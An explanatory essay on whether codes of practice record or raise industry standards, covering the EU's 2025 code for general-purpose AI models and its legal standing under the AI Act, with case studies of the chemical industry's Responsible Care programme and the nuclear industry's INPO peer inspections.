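# Codes of practice for AI safety and security: recording what companies already do, or requiring more

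## What a code of practice is and the two jobs it can do

In July 2025 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, published a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can handle many different tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The code describes one way for these companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what developers of the most advanced models should do about systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Since 2 August 2026 the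 Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to meet their duties.

Accounts of the chapter differ on whether it certifies what the leading companies already do or makes them do more, but they are compatible because each compares the code with something different. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared it with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company will limit severe risks from its models. It wrote that the frameworks the code requires "build upon" that policy. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared the chapter with the conduct of the industry and described it as a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". The European Commission compared the code with the law and maintains that it creates no new obligations.

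### Between law, standards and company policy

A code of practice is a written set of commitments or measures that organisations in a field agree to follow, or that an authority advises them to follow, usually without any direct legal duty to do so. A code usually has more detail than a law and takes less time to write than a technical standard, and no single company can change it alone. Laws bind everyone within their scope, but legislatures often state duties in general terms. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. Technical standards are much more precise, but standards bodies typically take years to agree on them. A company can write its own policy in weeks, and can rewrite it just as fast.

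The EU used a code for general-purpose AI models mainly because it was faster than writing technical standards, which EU product-safety laws such as the AI Act normally rely on to fill in the detail. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a commentary on the first draft for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli explained why standards were not an option. The duties on these models were to apply twelve months after the Act came into force, which was too soon for the standards bodies. There was also little to standardise, since only a handful of companies built such models and practices such as a risk management system were not yet common among them.

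The code also has a statute behind it, which earlier agreements on AI safety lacked. The think tank interface contrasted it on this point with the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and with the code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process.

### Why codify, and why raise the bar

A codifying code sets requirements that most of the organisations it covers already meet. Its main use is to let them show that they obey the law. A company told to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks has no obvious way to know when it has done enough, and its regulator has no obvious way to tell it. A list of agreed measures gives both something to check. The European Commission promises companies that sign the AI code less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way.

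Codifying existing practice also changes what lagging companies do. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the code during its drafting, noted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that several companies had yet to publish any safety framework, a policy on how they would assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Even an unambitious code would have meant new work for those companies. Codes of this sort are also quick to agree on, because few of the parties have to give anything up. That mattered in the EU, where the code had to be ready within nine months of the Act's entry into force.

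When it signs a code, even a company that already meets all the requirements gives up the freedom to stop meeting them without explanation. A signatory to the AI code may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

A bar-raising code requires most or all of the organisations it covers to change their conduct. One argument for such a code is that existing practice may be inadequate even among the leaders, in which case recording it would give official approval to something that does not work. CSET reported that almost none of the AI companies assessed had defined what level of risk they would accept, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities of the sort that could help bioterrorists. Another argument is that a company that spends more on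 safety than its rivals bears the cost alone, while a common requirement spreads it across all of them.

A code that records what companies already do can become a seal of approval that the established companies have designed for themselves. A code that requires more may attract no signatures, since companies can decline a voluntary document, or it may commit a whole industry to a method that later turns out to be poor. Samwald and colleagues partly addressed the risk of committing to a poor method. They wrote that if a provider, meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the market, can show equal or better safety results by a more efficient route, its innovation should be considered for wider adoption.

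Even if the code adds nothing to the Act, as the Commission says, it can still require companies to change, because the Act itself can demand more than they currently do. The legal duty is so open that a document spelling it out could force every company to do more, depending on how demanding a reading the drafters choose. Samwald and colleagues chose a fairly demanding one. They say appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", by which they mean the forefront of research, governance and technology. They place this above "best practice", which is what the leading providers accept as the best available method.

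### What counts as the baseline

Whether a code records what companies already do or requires more depends on the baseline, meaning what the companies it covers did before. That baseline could be defined in at least five ways. Suppose five AI companies let outside experts test a new model before release for 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 days. Suppose also that the company allowing 15 days is the most careful overall, while the one allowing 20 is lax about most other things. A code could set its minimum at any of these levels.

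| Clause set at the level of | Days required | Companies that must change |
|---|---|---|
| the weakest company | 0 | none |
| the typical company | 10 | two |
| the best company overall | 15 | three |
| the best practice found anywhere in the industry | 20 | four |
| something no company yet does | 30 | all five |

By the definitions above, a 10-day clause codifies, because three of the five companies already comply, and a clause of 15 days or more raises the bar. But the 10-day clause requires two companies to change, and the 20-day clause requires no change from one. So the same clause can codify for one company and raise the bar for another, and whether a company calls a code modest or onerous may mostly reflect what that company was already doing.

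A code that combines the best practices found at any company can require more than even the best company does, because no company leads on everything. If drafters take the testing period from one company, the security rules from another and the whistleblower policy from a third, every clause has a precedent, but no company complies with the whole code.

The real code is somewhat like this. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. When the final text came out, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, no company's framework fully covered all four. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and covered hacking incompletely, while Meta's framework left out loss of control. The code therefore required Anthropic to add manipulation. It would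 have required Meta to add loss of control, but Meta refused to sign.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is the natural place to look for signs that the code records what companies already do. For each safety measure in the code's third draft, it lists relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A match shows that the measure has a precedent, but not that the typical company does the same or that the company that published the passage acts on it. The drafts were also public from November 2024. If a company changed its policy to match a draft, the final code would look like a record of existing practice even if the draft had prompted that practice.

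### How a voluntary code acquires legal force

A voluntary code can still have legal consequences. Legislators can arrange this in several ways, which reward and burden different parties.

Britain places the burden on those who depart from a code. Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, may approve codes of practice as practical guidance on the law. It can write a code itself or approve someone else's, but it must first consult other bodies and obtain a minister's consent. It must do the same before it revises a code or withdraws its approval.

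Section 17 gives an approved code its legal force, although breaking the code is not an offence in itself. When an employer is tried for breaching the duty that the code explains, the prosecution may use the code as evidence. If the prosecution proves that the employer departed from a relevant provision, the court takes the corresponding part of the case as proved, unless it is satisfied that the employer met the duty in some other way. Suppose an approved code calls for yearly inspections of a certain machine. If the prosecution proves that an employer skipped one, the employer must then show that the machine was safe regardless. Section 17 gives no matching benefit to employers who follow the code.

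EU harmonised standards instead reward companies that comply. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A toymaker that follows the harmonised toy-safety standards, for instance, does not have to argue from first principles that its toys meet the EU's safety requirements. Toymakers may still use their own methods, but then they have to make that argument.

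Codes under the AI Act have a weaker effect than harmonised standards, a difference commentators often miss. In July 2025, CSET and the AI Frontiers commentary both wrongly stated that companies following the AI code would gain a presumption of conformity. Under Article 53(4), as it appears in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published, but only compliance with a harmonised standard gives it the presumption. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55(2) sets the same rules for models with systemic risk. Article 56 lets the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but this does not create a presumption of conformity.

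The drafters, Samwald and colleagues, wrote in the chapter's statement of objectives that adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Months earlier, in a CSIS commentary, Caroli had written that she expected the code to have effects similar to a presumption of compliance, but noted that only harmonised standards can legally provide one.

In practice the effects are similar. The European Commission and the member states have found the code adequate for showing compliance with the Act, and the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it. The Commission may also count adherence in a company's favour when it sets a fine. Companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. They must also explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis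 against the code. The code is therefore a yardstick even for a company that rejected it, much as an approved code in Britain is for an employer who ignored it.

Still, the lack of a presumption of conformity matters for a code that is supposed to raise standards. With a presumption, a company could do only what the code lists, and the authorities would have to prove that this was too little. Without one, the Commission can find that a signatory that followed the code has still broken the Act, so signatories have more reason to do more than the code lists. But they also have less legal certainty, which is what a code that records existing practice is best at providing.

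If a code is not ready in time, or if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies) finds it inadequate, Article 56 also allows the Commission to impose common rules of its own. Companies that dislike a draft code therefore have to consider that they might like the Commission's rules even less.

### Five questions to ask of any code

Legal force alone does not explain why conduct changed after some codes and hardly changed after others. Industries have sometimes strictly enforced codes that had no statute behind them, and some codes with official backing have gone unchecked. Five questions are useful for comparing codes.

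1. At what level did the code stand against existing practice, and by which baseline? A code that looks ambitious beside the typical firm may ask nothing of the best one.
2. Who wrote it? Companies know most about what is feasible and have the most to lose from a high bar. Regulators and outside experts have the opposite problem.
3. Who checked whether organisations followed it? The answer may be the organisations themselves, their competitors, paid auditors or a public authority, and these see very different amounts.
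4. What happened to those who fell short? Possible consequences run from nothing at all, through embarrassment among peers and loss of membership, to a fine or a criminal conviction.
5. Who could revise the code, and how often did they do it? The best practice of one year can be the ordinary practice of a few years later, so a bar-raising code that nobody revises becomes a codifying one. The European Commission has undertaken to review the AI code at least every two years, and each signatory will then decide whether to sign the new version.

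## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's code after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, the most of any industrial accident on record. In October 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted a code named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Chemical producers in Canada had started a programme of that name in the mid-1980s, and by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it.

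The American code had no statute behind it, so it is a fair test of what a code can achieve through its members' promises alone. Unusually, outsiders could also measure its effects, because since 1987 US manufacturers above a certain size have had to report each plant's toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belong to a trade association.

### What the code required and who checked

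The industry wanted to restore its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and its own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the starting point for most later research on the programme, describes how members responded by accepting ten guiding principles and six codes of management practice, which contained more than 100 practices. The codes covered community relations, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the safety of products after they leave the plant.

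These requirements were procedural. A company had to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but it set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply either by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year members assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how the association tightened this arrangement over the next decade.

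| Year | What the association did |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Made the code compulsory for members, with no deadline. Only a consultant saw each company's scores. |
| 1994 | Offered members an optional verification visit. |
| 1996 | Set a deadline of the end of 1999 and gave a board committee the names of companies that lagged. |
| 1998 | Required each company to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on it. |
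| 2000 | Decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. |

For verification, a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, interviewed staff and neighbours and walked round the site. The team checked that the company had, for example, a written plan for a transport accident, but did not judge whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and chose who could read it. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through the process.

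The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure. King and Lenox cite a trade magazine in which a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had reasons to be lenient. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another, and a trade association depends on its members' dues. It also had no regulator to call on, unlike the nuclear power industry's own inspection body.

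### What changed inside companies

Nash reports a 1995 study in which researchers interviewed staff at 16 mid-sized member companies. Some said the code had done little more than make them document what they already did. Others used it to advertise a good environmental record, and spoke of "formalizing" and "standardizing" existing work. A third group used it to improve their practices, and involved product managers and designers as well as environmental staff. The most enthusiastic companies thought their practices were already strong and used the code to go further. So inside the plant, the code mostly recorded existing practice, and it raised standards where managers already wanted to raise them.

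Almost every company changed how it dealt with outsiders. Employees did more with the communities around their plants. All 16 had set up safety audits of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. These parts of the code did require more than the ordinary practice of 1989. Nash suggests that a trade association meets less resistance when it regulates its members' suppliers and distributors than when it regulates the members themselves.

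### Adverse selection and shirking

Economists expect two problems with a code that nobody enforces. The first is adverse selection, in which poor performers join to look responsible. If outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, membership is worth most to the careless ones, because they face more lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. Membership also gives them some protection after an accident, because they can argue that they were following accepted practice. The second is shirking, which economists call moral hazard. Once a company has joined and the pressure on it has eased, it can save money by not complying.

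Supporters of Responsible Care expected its members to improve faster than other companies, with the worst performers gaining most. They thought this would happen because chief executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers, managers' values would change, and companies would share techniques.

King and Lenox tested the two expectations with the EPA's emissions reports for 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

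To compare plants fairly, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the EPA's thresholds for reporting spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. They counted a company as improving when its score fell from one year to the next.

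Members improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies that their other measures might have missed. But that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. King and Lenox concluded that the data weakly supported the claim that members did worse and did not support the claim that they did better.

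They also compared emissions before and after the code began. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. In a plant-level comparison, members sped up more than this, but still by less than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have done more to change companies outside it, perhaps because campaigners and others turned their attention to non-members. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

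They acknowledge that their measure has limits. Members may have reported emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier in 1990 and leave them with less real pollution to cut. Emissions were also the subject of only one of the six codes.

The evidence for adverse selection is mixed. In 1990 members emitted more than other companies of similar size in the same branch, and they were concentrated in the dirtier branches. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, interprets this as bad companies joining for protection. But the association dates back to 1872 and imposed the code on its existing members in 1989, so the code cannot have attracted them. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were dirtier than companies that stayed out, but so were the companies that left. King and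 Lenox saw no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. It seems more likely that polluting companies had always had more use for a trade association, and that the code was too undemanding to drive them away.

The evidence for shirking is stronger. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, members may differ from non-members in ways that affect pollution regardless of the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

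An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. With enough such plants, comparing them with similar plants outside the programme gives the effect of membership. This method doesn't work for companies with a single plant, so for the full sample the economists used two other influences on joining: whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed, and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

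One study found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, and raised pollution relative to the plant's size by 15.1%. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

The size of that estimate is uncertain. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, membership raised pollution per employee by an average of only 3% to 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. A simple comparison in the same paper put members' pollution per employee about 20% above non-members', so most of that gap came from differences between the two groups of companies rather than from membership itself. The estimates also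 cannot fully separate the code's effect from the other effects of belonging to the association, since every member had to adopt the code. But neither version gives any reason to think that the code reduced pollution on average. In the earlier one, the economists could confirm a reduction at only about 1% of members' plants.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place both of these studies among the most pessimistic in a substantial academic debate about voluntary pollution programmes in general. Some other researchers find such programmes quite effective.

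### Whether expulsion makes a difference

If poor performers join a programme because it won't expel them, one that does expel companies should attract better ones. Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing programmes run by four trade associations, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes and cleaner firms another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, and the less successful ones did not.

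Lenox offers this as a likely explanation, not as proof, and four programmes are too few to prove it. The codes also differed in other ways. According to Nash, the textile manufacturers' code was optional even for members of their association. About a third of members adopted it, mostly firms supplying brands such as The Gap and Levi's that had their own codes of conduct. A code like that would tend to attract cleaner firms even if nobody enforced it.

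The chemical distributors, who buy from the manufacturers and resell, went furthest in expelling members. Their association adopted its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for self-assessment. In 1995 it ended the membership of three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an independent firm, and nine more companies, whose names it did not publish, lost their membership for refusing.

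The distributors were stricter than the manufacturers because their customers and suppliers gave them a reason to be. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors, and distributors were tired of a separate inspection for each supplier. A single audit that all the manufacturers would trust saved them trouble, and a distributor that failed it risked losing business. The manufacturers' code therefore raised standards more reliably among distributors, who had not signed it, than among the manufacturers that had.

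### What the industry gained

The case for Responsible Care rested on the chemical companies' shared reputation. After Bhopal, Union Carbide's chairman said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Insurers began to refuse cover for chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. A company with an excellent record could still suffer for a competitor's accident, so it had a reason to care how its competitors behaved.

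Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much chemical companies lost when a competitor had an accident. They studied 735 companies with chemical operations and 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone. For the five days after each accident, they compared the other companies' share prices with the prices expected had it not happened. Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the value of other companies in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the adoption of Responsible Care it took off about 1.1%, and afterwards the loss was negligible. Over the whole period, an average accident took about 1% off the value of the company that had it.

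Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the recovery, and found that the time elapsed since the disaster did not account for it. Accidents at member companies in particular did less damage to the rest of the industry once the code was in force. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident.

This result can be explained without better safety. Under the code, companies had given thousands of plant tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising and improved an emergency centre that put experts in touch with people dealing with a spill. Neighbours and investors who already know something about a plant find less to alarm them in an accident there. Barnett and King quote a city manager who had toured an Exxon plant and said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he did not expect the industry to be safe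 all the time.

The whole industry shared the gains, so smaller companies, and those with little chemical production, could stay out and still benefit. Lenox argues that the largest companies with most of their business in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they gained from keeping the programme going even while others did little.

The code may also have done better on accidents, such as the one at Bhopal, than on emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied serious workplace accidents, those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Later researchers list their work among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. If that is right, King and Lenox, who measured emissions, tested the programme where it was weakest. Most companies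 have a stronger interest of their own in preventing explosions than in reducing lawful emissions.

### Outside certification

By the end of the 1990s, customers were pressing for independent checks. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least equivalent. Ford doubted the association's verification procedure and wanted an independent auditor.

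Researchers also put pressure on the industry. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King recalls that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. By 2002, the Duke Chronicle reported, the programme had replaced the old codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every participant needed certification by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents in the industry.

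King believes that the changes helped, citing a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak. It reports that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. But the article appeared in the year certification became compulsory, so it cannot have measured the effect of certification. King also claimed some of the credit for the reforms he was assessing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without independent certification, and their data end in 2001, so the poor results of the 1990s are not evidence against the reformed programme.

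The reformed code clearly required more proof from companies. When verification was optional and companies could keep the results to themselves, about half the members had not gone through it by 2000, and those that had were assessed partly by managers from other chemical companies. After 2005 every member had to satisfy an outside certifier to remain in the programme. It is less clear that the code required more of the plants themselves. A certifier who examines a management system can establish that a company sets targets and follows its procedures, which is more than anyone could establish in 1990, but a company with a sound system can still set modest targets.

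## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: peer inspection after Three Mile Island

Responsible Care had no compulsory outside checks for most of its first fifteen years. The utilities that own and run American nuclear power stations already had their own inspection body when Responsible Care began. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. That December the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that writes standards for running nuclear plants, sends teams to inspect them and grades what they find.

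The main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title echoes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives in a speech after the accident that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

### Why one accident threatened every utility

McCarthy's point was partly that electricity companies can burn coal or gas instead, so a country that loses confidence in nuclear power can do without it. In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), Taylor and Wolak contrast this with finance, which governments consider too important to close. The fear proved reasonable. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) says public reaction to Three Mile Island kept the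 American nuclear industry from expanding for more than thirty years.

Officials told Rees that before the accident, utilities had behaved like "independent baronies". The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island called for strict federal rules but also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. William Lee of Duke Power later recalled, in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI Insight* (1999), that the utilities had learned that complying with regulations did not necessarily make a plant safe. By the end of 1980, every utility running or building a nuclear plant in the United States had joined INPO.

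### From written objectives to a grade

INPO's code is a set of written "performance objectives and criteria", which it drafts with the industry. They describe an excellently run plant rather than minimum requirements. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), prepared for an international review, describes them as often going beyond federal requirements and difficult to meet consistently. INPO makes no allowance for a company's particular constraints, so if a labour agreement conflicts with an objective, the company has to resolve the conflict itself.

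Utility executives fill INPO's board. The founders considered appointing directors from outside the industry, but others argued that utilities would not accept the authority of such a board. So the companies that the code binds also control the organisation that writes it, as in the chemical industry, but the two industries' inspections are very different.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. About a third of its 15 to 20 members are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are working experts from other utilities who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. Members watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, real startups and shutdowns. They also look at whether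 managers notice and correct their own mistakes. The plant must answer each finding with specific commitments, and the next team checks whether it has kept them.

Peer inspection takes a lot of skilled labour. Utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. INPO also pays its own staff at industry rates, which government inspectorates often can't do.

After each inspection INPO grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). INPO gives the grade to the company's chief executive in private, but once a year its president gathers all the chief executives in a closed room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO congratulates only the plants graded 1. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the grades "hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the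 method "management by embarrassment". Colleagues may also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant.

In 2007 INPO reported that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant for years while the standards behind the grades had risen substantially. A plant that only maintained its old performance would have received a lower grade.

INPO at first distributed its inspection reports throughout the industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these early reports and found them tactful to the point of evasion, because chief executives worried about what a blunt report might do to them. INPO therefore began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its officials credit the change with making the inspections more candid.

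The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company through which plant owners insure one another against damage and lost production, uses INPO's assessments to set premiums and charges highly graded plants less. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to deal with a serious problem, after taking the matter to its chief executive and board, but had never done so by 2007. The chemical association never expelled anyone either, but expulsion would have mattered less there because a chemical company could trade perfectly well outside Responsible Care.

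INPO cannot close a plant. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which separately inspects plants against legal requirements. The two bodies meet four times a year. INPO keeps its dealings with individual companies private, but it must make sure the NRC learns of any defect or breach that the law requires a company to report. According to the oil spill commission, it also notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

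### Peach Bottom

The case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, established INPO's authority. The fullest account is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's directors on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and managers were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO brought the next inspection forward to December 1985, found standards "unacceptably low" and graded the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, sent a small team back in April 1986 and met Everett and Austin privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. In October 1986 INPO again inspected early, found slight improvement and raised the grade to 4.

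The NRC had criticised the plant too. Its assessment in June 1986 found sloppy work and defensive managers, and in November its chairman met Everett to express concern, but the plant kept running. The company's main response on the shop floor was to hire six engineers from General Electric and assign one to each shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to management and, when that changed nothing, told the NRC. *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (NRC, 1987) records that the NRC received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later it ordered the plant to shut.

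Later accounts give INPO too much credit for the Peach Bottom shutdown. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown order, and that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. But the plant operated for more than a year after its first 5, and the order followed a tip from control room workers. Two years of private pressure from fellow utilities had not changed the company.

INPO had more influence over what happened next. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that mostly blamed the operators. Pate told a committee of directors that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that its improvements probably wouldn't last because the approach at headquarters had not changed. A panel of industry experts that INPO had assembled at Everett's request agreed. INPO was therefore asking for more than it expected the NRC to require. In September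 the NRC also rejected the company's claim that the problems were confined to the plant, and INPO's inspectors again gave Peach Bottom a grade of 5.

In December an INPO manager gained access, after some resistance from Austin, to about seven inches of interview records from the company's internal investigation. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, operators who treated written procedures as mere guidelines, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. In a letter a month later, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also objected that the layers of outside assessors the company was adding, apparently to satisfy the NRC, would weaken the managers who were supposed to be responsible.

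Pate asked the company to pass the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and senior NRC officials, and he supplied copies for every director. The insurer could reconsider the company's cover, the NRC could refuse a restart, and the directors could replace the executives. Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Other top managers took what Rees calls "early retirement", and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

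The NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and, for the first time, fines for individual operators, 33 of them, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. It allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. Until then, the NRC could compel the company to act because the plant earned nothing while it stayed shut. INPO diagnosed the problems in the company's management, and directors found its diagnosis hard to dismiss because it came from people who ran nuclear plants themselves.

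### The safety record

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether an industry is improving, so researchers count smaller events. The most common measure is the number of scrams, rapid shutdowns in which control rods drop into the core to stop the reaction. Scrams strain equipment and usually mean something has gone wrong. INPO reported that a typical plant had six automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s, and that by 2007 most plants had none. Over the same period, workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their former level.

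*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) gives a more detailed record of the years around the accident. It covers 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and records the length of each of 5,349 periods of operation, from startup to the next shutdown. The yearly rates in this table are the number of shutdowns divided by the time the reactors spent running.

| Period | Average run (days) | Unplanned shutdowns per reactor per year of running | Of these, shutdowns that began with a scram |
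|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 1980–85 | 33 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 1986–91 | 53 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

A reactor's chance of an unplanned shutdown depends on how long it has been running and how recently engineers overhauled it. After adjusting for this, David and colleagues found that most of the improvement came after 1985. It was concentrated in the plants most prone to shutdowns before Three Mile Island, and most of the others showed no significant change.

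### How much of this INPO explains

INPO was one of several influences on the industry that arrived close together. In 1980 the NRC introduced a plan that required redesigned control rooms and better training, and it began inspecting plants more often and demanding more detailed reports. In the late 1980s it forced several plants to close for years. David and colleagues attribute the post-accident effort mainly to the NRC, though they credit both the NRC and INPO with the growth in training. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

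INPO began grading plants in 1983, so gains after 1985 could reflect its grades, the NRC's shutdowns or both. The worst plants improved most, but that doesn't show which was responsible, because INPO and the NRC both gave those plants the most attention. Plants that had been unusually bad in the late 1970s would also probably have improved somewhat anyway. King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical industry's programme with non-members, but nobody can make that comparison here because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO.

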